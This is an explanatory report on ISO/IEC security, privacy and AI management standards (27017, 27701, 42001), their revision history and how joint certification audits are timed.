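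Control 5.38 likewise keeps the title of CLD.6.3.1. The other two controls in the 2026 edition, on partners and on unauthorized use, have titles that don't correspond to any of the seven. The foreword to the final draft says only that the drafters merged some controls, removed others and introduced several. Monitoring, for example, now has an informative annex, which gives background but contains no control.

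The 2015 edition was more explicit about how to combine it with ISO/IEC 27001. ITU states that an organisation that wanted to use the extra controls in a conforming management system "should extend its statement of applicability" to include them. This instruction opened the annex that held the CLD controls. The 2025 draft still had such an annex, but the final draft moved the controls into the main clauses, where 5.38 and 5.39 follow 5.37, and 8.35 and 8.36 follow 8.34. The controls keep their CLD mark.

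In both editions, organisations use risk assessment to decide whether they need a given control. ITU describe customers and providers selecting controls through risk assessment and treatment, and adding others if necessary. In the final draft, legal, regulatory and contractual requirements also affect the choice. A contract may be the most effective of these, because a large customer can insist on all four cloud controls whatever the result of the provider's own assessment.

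### When the base standard changes

In February 2022, ISO and IEC published an edition of ISO/IEC 27002 that arranged the controls in four clauses instead of the 2013 edition's 14 (numbered 5 to 18). ISO/IEC 27001 adopted the new list in its Annex A that October. The cloud standard, which is based on ISO/IEC 27002, followed in July 2026, more than four years after the 2022 edition.

In the meantime, the cloud standard's references still used the old numbering of ISO/IEC 27002. Its 2015 edition listed the separation of duties, the rule that no employee should control a sensitive process alone, as control 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27002, but that control is 5.3 in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002. CLD.9.5.1 was numbered to follow the old Clause 9, which covered access control and ended at 9.4, but the new edition has no Clause 9. A cloud provider with an up-to-date Statement of Applicability therefore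 had to translate between the two numbering schemes or keep a few rows with outdated numbers.

The base standard had also added a control on the use of cloud services, 5.23, a subject the add-on already covered. The 2015 cloud standard had no guidance for this control because it was published seven years earlier.

Part of the delay came from the number of bodies involved. Work on the second edition started in 2022 as a collaboration between SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for cloud computing (SC 38), an ITU study group and the Cloud Security Alliance. According to an earlier version of the ISO27001security page, this needed "careful scheduling" of several parallel activities. National bodies voted on the draft from February to April 2025 and on the final draft from April to June 2026. ITU's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the twin of the second edition,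 was approved on 11 December 2025, some months before ISO's last ballot opened.

ISO meanwhile confirmed ISO/IEC (2015), the old cloud standard, on 27 October 2024, although its replacement was already under development. Confirmation keeps a standard in force without changing it, so users still had a cloud standard, but with the outdated numbers. This affected other documents too. In March 2026 the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO/IEC 27017 (2015)* (2026), which matches the cloud standard to a large common catalogue of controls, still covered the 2015 edition, the only one available. The mapping went out of date four months later.

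Some lag is unavoidable, because drafters cannot write guidance on a control until they know it will be kept. But four years is a long time in cloud computing, and AI changes even faster. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 27002 is due for review by 2027. If that review leads to another reorganisation, the cloud standard could fall behind again soon after catching up.

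### Other control add-ons

ISO and IEC have applied the same method to other fields. ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data that public cloud providers process on behalf of their customers. Its third edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, was published in August 2025. ISO/IEC 27011 serves telecom operators, and ISO/IEC 27019 serves the energy industry. ISO 27799, for health care, comes from ISO's health informatics committee, so committees other than SC 27 can also write add-ons to ISO/IEC 27002. ISO/IEC 27701, on privacy management, and ISO/IEC 42001 took different forms.

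### The rulebook that SC 27 withdrew

SC 27 once had a standard, ISO/IEC 27009, on how to write such documents. The first edition appeared in 2016 and the second in April 2020. Edward Humphreys led the working group that developed it. The Auditor, an online trade magazine, quoted him as saying that the group had already produced the telecom, cloud and energy versions and had concluded that a common structure and language would make later ones more effective and avoid duplication.

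The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), was 18 pages long. It used "sector" loosely, for any domain, application area or market, and allowed drafters to:

- add requirements to those in ISO/IEC 27001
- refine or interpret existing requirements
- add controls to Annex A and ISO/IEC 27002, or modify the controls there
- add to or modify the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002

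The one firm limit was that no addition or refinement could invalidate a requirement of ISO/IEC 27001. The ISO/IEC contents list shows two compulsory templates, one for standards related to ISO/IEC 27001 and optionally ISO/IEC 27002, and one for standards related only to ISO/IEC 27002. A drafter could therefore use ISO/IEC 27009 for either a dependent extension, which adds requirements, or a control add-on like the cloud standard.

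The permission to interpret requirements sat awkwardly with the general rules for sector versions, as the JTC 1 supplement of 2024 set them out.

ISO and IEC withdrew ISO/IEC 27009 on 3 May 2023 and, on the same day, recorded a preliminary project to revise it as abandoned. The catalogue entries give no reasons. The only explanation on record is in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27009:2020*, which reports that SC 27 chose to stop maintaining the standard because so few people used it, especially outside the committee. The commentator welcomed the decision and thought that a diagram or a single sentence could have replaced the document.

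Low use is a plausible reason for the withdrawal, since the standard's main readers were the committee's own drafters, but this explanation comes from one commentator. SC 27 has continued to revise its add-ons since then, as the new cloud standard shows. But anyone writing an AI security add-on now would have no current template from SC 27 and would have to rely on the general ISO/IEC Directives and the example of documents such as ISO/IEC 27017.

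### Two controls with one number

An annex to the withdrawn rulebook set out the advantages and disadvantages of different ways to number additional controls, a small problem that remains unsolved. The cloud standard continues the numbering of ISO/IEC 27002, which ends at 5.37 for organisational controls and 8.34 for technological ones. If a second add-on did the same, its control numbers could clash with the cloud standard's.

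If a telecom or AI add-on were numbered the same way, its first organisational control would also be 5.38 and its first technological control 8.35. A company that used two such add-ons could then have two controls called 8.35 in its Statement of Applicability, one on separating cloud customers and the other on something different. A reference to "control 8.35" in a contract would be ambiguous.

The CLD prefix in the final draft prevents this if people use it. But ISO27001security lists the published edition's four controls by number alone, and a compliance manager could easily do the same in a spreadsheet. A column for each control's source, like the one in the payroll firm's statement, also solves the problem.

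A numbering clash with the base standard would be harder to avoid. If the next edition of ISO/IEC 27002 added one organisational control and kept the present arrangement, the new control would naturally be 5.38, a number the cloud standard already uses. Either the drafters of ISO/IEC 27002 would have to skip the numbers that add-ons have taken, or the cloud controls would have to be renumbered and every Statement of Applicability that cites them corrected.

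## From extension to separate standard: privacy and AI management

The cloud standard contains only advice, so organisations cannot be certified against it. Certificates are useful for privacy because data protection laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give organisations duties towards the people whose data they hold, and customers often want proof that a supplier takes those duties seriously. SC 27 therefore gave its privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701, requirements that an auditor can check. The 2019 edition was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, but the 2025 edition is a separate standard. SC 42 made ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, separate from the start.

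### How the privacy extension worked

According to the ISO/IEC catalogue, SC 27's working group on identity management and privacy technologies drafted the first edition of ISO/IEC 27701. It came out in August 2019. The American law firm Foley suggested in *ISO/IEC 27701 At-A-Glance* that it might become the de facto standard of care for protecting personal data.

The text was closely tied to other standards, as the contents list of the Irish edition shows (ISO, 2021). Clause 5 has requirements related to ISO/IEC 27001, and Clause 6 has guidance related to ISO/IEC 27002. Clauses 7 and 8 add guidance for controllers and processors of personal data. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The payroll firm from the cloud example is a processor of its 300 customers' salary records and a controller of its own staff's records.

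The 2019 edition relied on the management clauses of ISO/IEC 27001 and had none of its own. Clause 5 required organisations to extend the ISO/IEC 27001 requirements that mention information security to the protection of privacy. The security policy, risk assessment, internal audit and management review therefore had to cover privacy too. Clause 5 also added a few requirements, such as deciding whether the organisation is a controller, a processor or both. An organisation could meet Clause 5 only if it also met ISO/IEC 27001.

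For the payroll firm, the extension would mainly have changed the risk assessment. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the firm had already recorded the risk that one employer might see another's salaries. Under the extension, it would also have had to look for harm that involves no leak. For example, if the firm used its customers' salary records to build a pay comparison service, the records might never leave its machines. Its security would be intact, but it would be using people's data for a purpose their employers had not agreed to.

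Two annexes listed privacy controls, 31 for controllers and 18 for processors. One of the processor controls limited the firm to processing personal data for the purposes in its customers' instructions. The firm had to compare its own controls with the relevant privacy annexes and Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, and justify in its Statement of Applicability any annex controls it left out. Unlike a control add-on such as the cloud standard, a dependent extension can impose this duty.

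### Ties to old editions

The privacy extension cited the 2013 editions of ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. Under ISO's rules, a dated reference applies only to the edition it cites, so the extension remained tied to those editions until October 2025. For three years, its guidance on security controls followed an arrangement that ISO/IEC 27002 no longer used.

An undated reference, which automatically points to the newest edition, would not have helped much, because an extension that comments on another standard clause by clause stops making sense once that standard's clause numbers change.

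European standards bodies had meanwhile added another layer. *Privacy Information Management System per ISO/IEC 27701* (2024), the European standard EN 17926, refines the privacy extension for use in Europe, where the GDPR applies. It was based on the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701, the only one available at the time. A company that used EN 17926 therefore also relied on that edition and on the two standards it extended, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. ISO and IEC withdrew the 2019 edition in October 2025.

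### The edition of October 2025

The management clauses take up about ten of the new edition's 64 pages. Most of the rest is the controls in Annex A and about 30 pages of advice on implementing them in Annex B. ISMS.online, a compliance software company, compared the two editions clause by clause. Its comparison and the ISO/IEC contents list show where the old material went.

| In the 2019 edition | In the 2025 edition |
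|---|---|
| Clause 5, which extended ISO/IEC 27001 to privacy | Clauses 4 to 10, a full set of management clauses |
| Clause 6, guidance on the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 | Table A.3, with 29 information security controls |
| Clauses 7 and 8, guidance for controllers and processors | Annex B |
| Annexes A and B, privacy controls | Annex A, in separate tables for controllers and processors |

The drafters removed ISO/IEC 27000 (the security vocabulary), ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 from the normative references, the documents an organisation needs in order to apply the standard. Only ISO/IEC 29100, a framework of privacy terms and principles, remains.

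The 29 security controls replace what users of the extension used to get from ISO/IEC 27001. They include information classification, identity management, access rights, staff training and security terms in supplier agreements. The two tables of privacy controls bring the total to 78, by ISMS.online's count. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 security controls, so an organisation that adopts only the privacy standard checks its security against a list less than a third as long. It may need other controls and add them itself, but it does not have to explain any it leaves out.

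DNV, the certification body, says the requirements and guidance consist of existing elements from the 2019 edition and the 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. But it also lists expanded guidance for controllers and processors among the improvements, and on a later page it mentions "more comprehensive privacy controls". ISMS.online finds that the privacy controls and their requirements are unchanged, which fits better with DNV's account of where the text came from.

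### Reasons for the separation

ISO/IEC give no reason in the foreword for making the standard independent. According to the introduction, organisations can still align or integrate their privacy system with others, particularly one based on ISO/IEC 27001.

The published reasons for the change come mainly from companies that sell audits, training or software. DNV expects it to make privacy certification accessible to more organisations. BSI, in its guide to the changes in ISO/IEC 27701, also describes dropping the ISO/IEC 27001 prerequisite as a benefit. ISMS.online reports that organisations had called for a standard that did not depend on a security management system. These companies gain from a larger market, and none gives figures on how many organisations the old rule had put off. Still, the basic point is sound, since a charity or a marketing agency may have good reason to prove that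 it handles personal data properly and little reason to certify all its information security.

### Moving existing certificates

Organisations certified to the 2019 edition already have most of what the 2025 edition requires. Their information security management system covers the management clauses, and their controls will largely match the 29 in the new table. An annex to the 2025 edition shows how it corresponds to the old one.

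When the new edition came out, DNV expected guidance on the transition within weeks, but in June 2026 a DNV page still listed the rules as pending. The IAF, the association that sets them, needed more time because the standard had become independent. By then DNV, which had earlier advised certificate holders to start preparing, suggested that they wait. It expected a transition period of at most three years and possibly only two. ISMS.online gives October 2028 as the deadline, three years after publication, but may be assuming the usual maximum.

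Separating a standard from its base therefore affects certification as well as the text. The certification arrangements for the 2019 edition assumed that an ISO/IEC 27001 audit accompanied the privacy audit, so the IAF could not carry them over unchanged.

### AI management as a separate standard

ISO (2023) published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. Its only normative reference is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged for use in India.

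The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 explains why AI may need management beyond that of ordinary IT systems. Some AI systems make decisions that nobody can easily explain. Developers train many systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, and some systems keep learning and changing their behaviour while in use. An extension of ISO/IEC 27001 would have addressed these concerns poorly, because an unfair or unexplainable decision can do harm without any loss of information.

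Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine its role for each AI system, since the role affects which requirements and controls apply. Example roles include provider, developer, deployer, user, system integrator and data supplier. The wholesaler with the invoice agent would be a deployer and a customer, and the company that rents it the model would be a provider. This is more flexible than the cloud standard's two columns, but the organisation has to work out for itself what follows from its role.

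### The 38 controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example of what the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Reviews its AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Sets up a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computers and skills an AI system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assesses effects on individuals and on society |
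| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Keeps event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Records where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plans how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Ensures that people use the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers |

An organisation chooses among these controls through risk treatment, as under ISO/IEC 27001. The guidance in Annex B is normative, so the organisation must consider it, but can implement a control in its own way without having to justify departing from the guidance.

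The controls are mostly about process and records. Of the 38, 25 require the organisation to document something, such as a deployment plan, its data quality criteria or its reasons for selecting data. No control sets a level of performance. Under control A.6.2.4, for example, the developer of a fraud detector must define how it will test the system and what counts as a pass. It may choose a score that balances missed frauds against false alarms, and it sets the minimum score itself. An auditor can check that the developer chose a threshold and applied it, but the standard gives no basis for calling the threshold too low.

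Davies describes the standard as "light on detail" and without guiding principles on the use of AI. He considers this suitable for organisations developing their own frameworks, but unhelpful to anyone who wants a complete template for self-regulation. The lack of detail and principles also makes the standard neutral between jurisdictions, which may suit a multinational, though following it does not ensure compliance with any particular law.

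### The AI system impact assessment

The most distinctive requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI system impact assessment in Clause 6.1.4, which covers how an AI system might affect individuals, groups and societies, whether or not the organisation itself is harmed.

The organisation first defines a process, including who performs the assessment and what triggers one. Suggested triggers in the guidance are the system's complexity and degree of automation, the importance of its purpose, and the sensitivity of its data. The assessment must cover the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse in the technical and social setting where the system will operate. The organisation documents the results and considers them in its risk assessment.

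The wholesaler might begin its assessment of the invoice agent with its suppliers. Many could be sole traders who depend on prompt payment, so an agent that misreads handwritten invoices could cause them financial trouble. The assessment should also include benefits, such as faster payment for other suppliers. It should cover foreseeable misuse too, such as an attacker hiding an instruction in an invoice to steal the customer list, which would harm the customers on it. If the wholesaler later let the agent approve payments without a person's consent, the increased automation would be a reason to assess it again.

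Davies points out that the exercise resembles the data protection impact assessment familiar to privacy staff, and expects organisations to benefit from combining the two. Annex B also allows organisations to use existing assessments in fields such as security and privacy, provided they check whether these deal adequately with AI.

The standard does not prohibit deployment, whatever the assessment finds. The wholesaler must consider the harm the agent might do to suppliers, but its own management accepts the remaining risk. The wholesaler also decides which interested parties, if any, may see the results, so the affected suppliers have no right under the standard to read them.

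### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains on security

The word "security" does not appear in any of the 38 controls. It appears in the definitions, the notes and the guidance, where the main passages are these:

- The definitions repeat that of information security from ISO/IEC 27000, the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- A note to Clause 6.1.4 allows an organisation to require a separate security impact assessment, for example for safety-critical systems.
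- The guidance on roles (B.3.2) names security as an area that may need someone in charge.
- The guidance on design documents (B.6.2.3) includes the security threats considered over the system's life, and names three that are specific to AI.
- The guidance on operation (B.6.2.6) advises the organisation to identify AI-specific threats to the systems it develops or uses.
- The guidance on data (B.7.2) mentions threats that arise because AI development depends on data.
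- The guidance on incidents (B.8.4) covers security breaches and refers to ISO/IEC 27001 for details of incident management.
- Annex C lists security as a possible objective and notes that machine learning raises issues beyond classical information security.

The three threats are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the data a model learns from. Model stealing means copying a model, either by taking its files or by imitating its answers. Model inversion means recovering training data from a model's behaviour. The list therefore covers the weight theft RAND describes, as a form of model stealing. It is open-ended, but it does not name the attack that plants an instruction in an invoice.

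The advice names these threats but does not cover how to restrict staff access to model files, what an agent may do with its tools, or how to test either. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves access control, encryption, network security, building security and incident handling to ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation has to add such controls only if its own risk assessment shows it needs them.

### Annex D and the other management standards

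Annex D of the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains how to use ISO/IEC 42001 with other management standards. Because an AI system includes ordinary software, computers and networks as well as a model, the annex advises against managing security, safety, privacy and environmental impact separately for the AI part and the rest of the system. It calls integration with the relevant standards "essential for responsible development and use of an AI system".

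The annex covers three standards in some detail. An organisation that wants to manage security as thoroughly as it manages AI can implement ISO/IEC 27001 and then carry out the security-related parts of ISO/IEC 42001 within that standard's management system. It can use ISO/IEC 27701 in the same way for personal data. Implementing ISO 9001, the quality standard, may strengthen customers' confidence in the organisation. The annex also lists sector-specific standards, including ISO 22000 for food safety and ISO 13485 for medical devices.

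Despite the word "essential", Annex D is informative and contains no requirements. Its references to the rest of the standard are also imprecise. It cites B.6.1.2 for controls related to information security, but that passage is about development objectives and mentions security only as a use of AI. Security threats are covered in B.6.2.3 and B.6.2.6.

### Dependence and duplication

The 2019 privacy standard depended on ISO/IEC 27001, so it did not have to repeat its text. The drafters needed only one instruction to apply a whole set of management clauses to privacy, and a company could not claim to manage privacy while ignoring security. But every user had to adopt ISO/IEC 27001 first, and the extension became outdated as the editions it cited did.

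Organisations that have no use for the base standard can adopt a separate one, but the separate standard has to repeat text from the base. The copied management clauses cause little trouble, because ISO maintains the shared text centrally and committees have to justify deviations from it. The clauses can still change at different times in different standards. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 already contained the sentence on climate change when it appeared in December 2023, two months before ISO added it to ISO/IEC 27001 by amendment.

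Nobody maintains the other copied text in this way. The steps for treating risk already differ between ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the Statement of Applicability to record whether each necessary control is in place, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not. Only ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to align the necessary controls with its AI objectives and communicate them internally. A company using both standards can write one statement, but it must follow the stricter rule on each point.

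Drafters also make mistakes when they repeat text. The ISO definition of a Statement of Applicability cites entry 3.23 for the meaning of "control", but 3.23 defines information security and "control" is entry 3.21. Annex B restates the controls of Annex A as advice, with "should" in place of "shall", except in B.7.6, which keeps the binding "shall". These mistakes are harmless, but one committee made them within a single document. Keeping text the same across two documents that different committees revise in different years is much harder.

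SC 27 copied 29 security controls into the privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701, so everyone who uses it has to consider a minimum set of security measures. If the next revision of ISO/IEC 27002 changes those measures, the privacy standard will contain the old versions until SC 27 revises it too. SC 42 copied no security controls into ISO/IEC 42001, so it has none that can go out of date, and the 2025 rewrite of ISO/IEC 27701 made only a title in its bibliography outdated. But the wholesaler could obtain an AI management certificate without comparing its access rules with any list of security controls, even though its agent can read the whole customer database.

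Requiring ISO/IEC 27001 as a prerequisite is more reasonable for some organizations than for others. A company that guards valuable model weights needs nearly everything in that standard anyway, so the requirement would add little to its work. A firm with a dozen employees and one AI agent might give up at that first step.

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for voluntary use but drafted a separate standard for a legal duty under the EU's AI Act. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard without modification on 13 March 2026, according to the foreword to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology*. The standards bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, which must include elements such as a strategy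 for complying with the Act and procedures for reporting serious incidents. CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, drafted prEN 18286 for this duty and opened it to public enquiry in October 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own objectives and accept risks by its own criteria, so a certificate to it cannot show that a provider has met a legal minimum. An AI security standard that leaves its users as much discretion would probably meet the same obstacle if a regulator wanted to rely on it.

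## How the standards are audited together, and what a certificate shows

A company can have one team of auditors examine its security against ISO/IEC 27001 and its AI management against ISO/IEC 42001 in a single audit, and receive two certificates. In 2026 the British Assessment Bureau awarded both to Dynascale, a technology group in the Isle of Man that sells AI and workforce management tools, after a combined audit that found no failures to meet either standard (Isle of Man Today, *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance*, 2026). How much a customer can learn from the two certificates depends largely on how long the auditors spent and which parts of the company they examined.

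### From accreditation body to certificate

Certification bodies such as the British Assessment Bureau, not ISO, issue the certificates, and the company under audit pays them. A certifier could win customers by being lenient, so accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and impartial. UKAS does this in the United Kingdom, RvA in the Netherlands, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States.

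A certifier needs separate accreditation for each standard. BSI (2026) announced in March that ANAB, in addition to UKAS and RvA, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. DQS (2026), another certifier, had announced the same approval from ANAB in February. Both approvals came more than two years after ISO and IEC published the standard. Customers who see a familiar name on a new kind of certificate should therefore check that the certifier's accreditation covers that standard.

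Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, with teams of peers regularly assessing each member, according to IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024). Members then accept certificates issued under one another's accreditation, so a company can use a certificate from one country to reassure customers in another. Certificates from outside this system have no official standing, according to *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, a guide from the consultancy IT Governance.

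On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over this work from the IAF and from the equivalent association for laboratories. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the existing accreditation requirements still apply and the old marks should remain valid until at least January 2029. Certifiers therefore still follow documents that carry the IAF's name, including the one on joint audits.

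### The standards for auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for all certifiers of management systems. Further standards add rules for particular fields: ISO/IEC 27006-1 for security, ISO/IEC 27706 for privacy and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI. A certifier cannot use any of these three without ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO and IEC kept this dependence for the auditors' standards, although the privacy standard itself no longer depends on another standard. Dependence suits auditors better because every certifier needs the base standard anyway.

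Steve Watkins, a co-editor of the security auditors' standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1, explains in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024) that it extends the general rules on impartiality, competence, certificates, the conduct of audits, minimum audit time and appeals. A table in an annex suggests how auditors might review each control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. It lists possible evidence and, for some controls, suggests testing the system or inspecting something in person.

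The 2024 edition replaced one from 2015, and certifiers had to apply it to all their clients by 31 March 2026. The new edition no longer requires certifiers to get approval from their accreditation body when remote work exceeds 30% of the planned on-site time, though they must report how much they used remote auditing and how well it worked. It also dropped numerical requirements for auditors' experience, such as four years of full-time work. Certifiers must still show that their auditors are competent, but they have more freedom in how they judge competence.

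ISO/IEC 42006 followed in 2025. BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for specific competence criteria. A security auditor experienced in checking access rights may know little about how to judge a developer's tests for bias. The contents listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) also include rules on audit time, worked examples and a certificate template.

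### The three-year cycle

The first audit has two stages. In Stage 1 the auditors check whether the management system is ready and plan the rest of the audit. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a certifier's guide for its customers, describes a Stage 1 visit that usually lasts two days, during which the auditor discusses the company's direction with top management and learns about the life cycle and possible effects of its AI systems. In Stage 2 the auditors look for evidence that the company does what its documents describe.

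Auditors record a nonconformity when they find that the company has not met a requirement, and the company must correct serious ones before it is certified. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier does a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the management system fails in the meantime.

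A certificate held by DIN, the German standards institute, shows what a customer receives. TÜV SÜD (2025) certifies that DIN has an information security management system "according to 'Statement of Applicability'" and meets ISO/IEC 27001. The certificate covers the development, operation and support of digital platforms for managing standards, and runs from August 2025 to August 2028. It does not list the controls or describe the risks DIN considered. Those details are in documents that an organisation may keep private.

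### How a control add-on appears on a certificate

The payroll firm from the cloud example borrowed control 8.35, on separating customers, from ISO/IEC 27017. It cannot be certified to that standard, but it may want customers to know that it uses the cloud controls.

Clause 8.2.3 of ISO/IEC 27006-1 lets the certifier mention on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that the firm took controls from another document, but forbids implying that the firm conforms to that document. Watkins includes this among the main changes in the 2024 edition. The payroll firm's certificate might thus record that its Statement of Applicability includes controls from ISO/IEC 27017, and a hurried customer could easily mistake that note for a second certificate.

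A certificate's mention of a standard also shows little about which controls the firm chose. A firm that adopted one of the four cloud controls could name the same document as a firm that adopted all of them. Customers who want to know whether a firm adopted control 8.35 must ask for its Statement of Applicability. An add-on for AI security would have the same limitation unless its drafters required users to publish the controls they chose.

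### Counting the audit days

Certifiers base the length of an audit mainly on the number of people in scope. IT Governance reproduces the table of audit lengths for ISO/IEC 27001 from the 2015 edition of the auditors' standard. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from the audit firm Sensiba, reproduces the table for AI management, where the length also depends on the organisation's role. An AI producer, for example, is responsible for the whole life cycle of a product that uses AI, from design to deployment.

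| People in scope | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001: user, developer or provider | ISO/IEC 42001: producer | ISO/IEC 42001: several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

The days are for the first audit. Up to 175 people, the figures for an AI producer are identical to those for information security.

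Suppose the wholesaler with the invoice agent has 100 workers and the whole firm is in scope for ISO/IEC 27001. The table then gives 12 days of audit time. Certifiers read the table as a continuous scale, not a series of steps, according to *Audit time for ISO/IEC 27006* (2018), guidance from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies. The exact figure could therefore differ slightly.

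For ISO/IEC 42001, only people whose work affects the AI management system count toward audit time. Sensiba advises including support staff such as the IT and security teams, and converting part-time involvement and contractors' hours into full-time equivalents. If 24 accounts clerks spend half their time working with the agent, they count as 12 people. Five IT and security staff, two managers and a full-time contractor bring the total to 20. The wholesaler is an AI user, so its ISO/IEC 42001 audit takes 4.5 days. Auditing the two standards separately would take 16.5 days in total.

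### The same firm in one audit

For a joint audit, IAF (2023) requires the certifier to calculate the time for each standard separately, add the results, and adjust the total. The wholesaler's starting point is therefore still 16.5 days. The certifier may raise the figure if the combination makes the audit more complex, or lower it by at most 20%. The reduction depends on two percentages.

The certifier estimates how far the organisation runs a single management system from seven characteristics, including shared documents, joint internal audits, a common approach to policy and objectives, and one set of responsibilities. All seven correspond to clauses that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 share, and none involves the controls in their annexes.

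The other percentage measures how many of the standards each auditor can audit:

100 × [(X₁ − 1) + (X₂ − 1) + … + (Xₙ − 1)] / [Z × (Y − 1)]

X is the number of relevant standards each auditor is qualified for, Y is the number of standards in the audit, and Z is the number of auditors. Suppose the certifier sends the wholesaler two auditors, one qualified for both standards and the other only for security. The sum is (2 − 1) + (1 − 1) = 1. Dividing this by 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 gives 50%.

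The certifier then finds the reduction in a grid, which gives these results for the wholesaler:

| Level of integration | Auditors' qualifications | Reduction | Audit days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Neither auditor covers both standards (0%) | None | 16.5 |
| 70% | One of the two covers both (50%) | 10% | 14.9 |
| 70% | Both cover both (100%) | 15% | 14.0 |
| 90% | Both cover both (100%) | 20% | 13.2 |

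In the best case, the wholesaler would save 3.3 audit days. IT Governance estimates certifiers' fees at €400 to €1,250 a day, so the saving would be €1,320 to €4,125 on a bill that would otherwise be €6,600 to €20,625. The estimate is for ISO/IEC 27001 audits, and auditors of AI management systems may charge more while there are few of them.

The time savings come from steps such as holding one opening meeting, writing one report, and checking common elements like document control once. The auditors still have to cover every applicable requirement of both standards. They confirm the level of integration during Stage 1, and if the wholesaler turns out to have two separate sets of documents, the certifier adds the time back.

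The cap stays at 20% no matter how many standards the audit covers. If the wholesaler added a certifiable AI security standard that needed another 4.5 days, the starting point would rise to 21 days and the shortest joint audit to 16.8. The third certificate would add 3.6 audit days in the first year even for a firm with a fully integrated system. A control add-on would not need its own audit calculation, because the auditors would examine its controls as part of the ISO/IEC 27001 audit, though they might need some extra time.

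### Two unsettled points about reductions

IT Governance notes that the audit time for ISO/IEC 27001 may fall to 70% of the table's figure, which would cut the wholesaler's 12 days to 8.4. Under the IAF's rules, the certifier applies each standard's own adjustments before adding the times together, so on a plain reading the 20% reduction could come on top. The total would then be 80% of 12.9 days, or 10.3 days, instead of 16.5. European Accreditation's *Maximum reduction of audit time* includes a similar question about combining reductions, where the first is up to 30% under the IAF's general rules on audit time.

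European Accreditation's *Applicability of IAF MD11* describes a certifier that was accredited for ISO 9001 but not for ISO 14001, audited both together, and shortened the ISO 9001 audit accordingly. The same could happen with security and AI management, because a certifier may be accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 years before it is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The accredited security audit would then be shorter because of time spent on an AI audit that no accreditation body supervises. The IAF's document on joint audits requires the audit team to be competent in every standard being audited, but does not mention this case.

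### Findings that affect both certificates

A joint audit can produce one report or two, but the auditors must state which standard each finding concerns. If the wholesaler has skipped its internal audit, it has failed Clause 9.2 of both standards. If it has not assessed the agent's effects on suppliers, it has failed only ISO/IEC 42001.

If staff who left months ago can still open the customer database, the auditor has found an information security problem. The invoice agent uses the same database, and when one certifier audits both standards, IAF requires it to consider what a nonconformity under one means for the other. If the certifier suspends or withdraws one certificate, it must also investigate the effect on the rest. Separate certifiers would have no such duty, and the one auditing AI might never learn of the database problem.

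The audit team as a whole must be competent in every standard under audit, but the team leader needs competence in only one. A security specialist can therefore lead an AI audit if another team member is competent in AI.

### Headcount and risk

The tables make audits predictable and discourage certifiers from competing by offering very short ones. But headcount is a poor measure of how much damage an attacker could do. A payroll firm and an AI developer with 100 staff each would both start from 12 audit days for ISO/IEC 27001, even if the developer's model weights had cost many millions of dollars to produce.

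Audit time also grows slowly with the number of staff. Under the 2015 table, a developer with 2,000 staff would start from 21 days, less than twice the figure for a firm with 100. Certifiers can adjust the time up or down for other factors, so a careful certifier might give a developer of frontier models considerably more.

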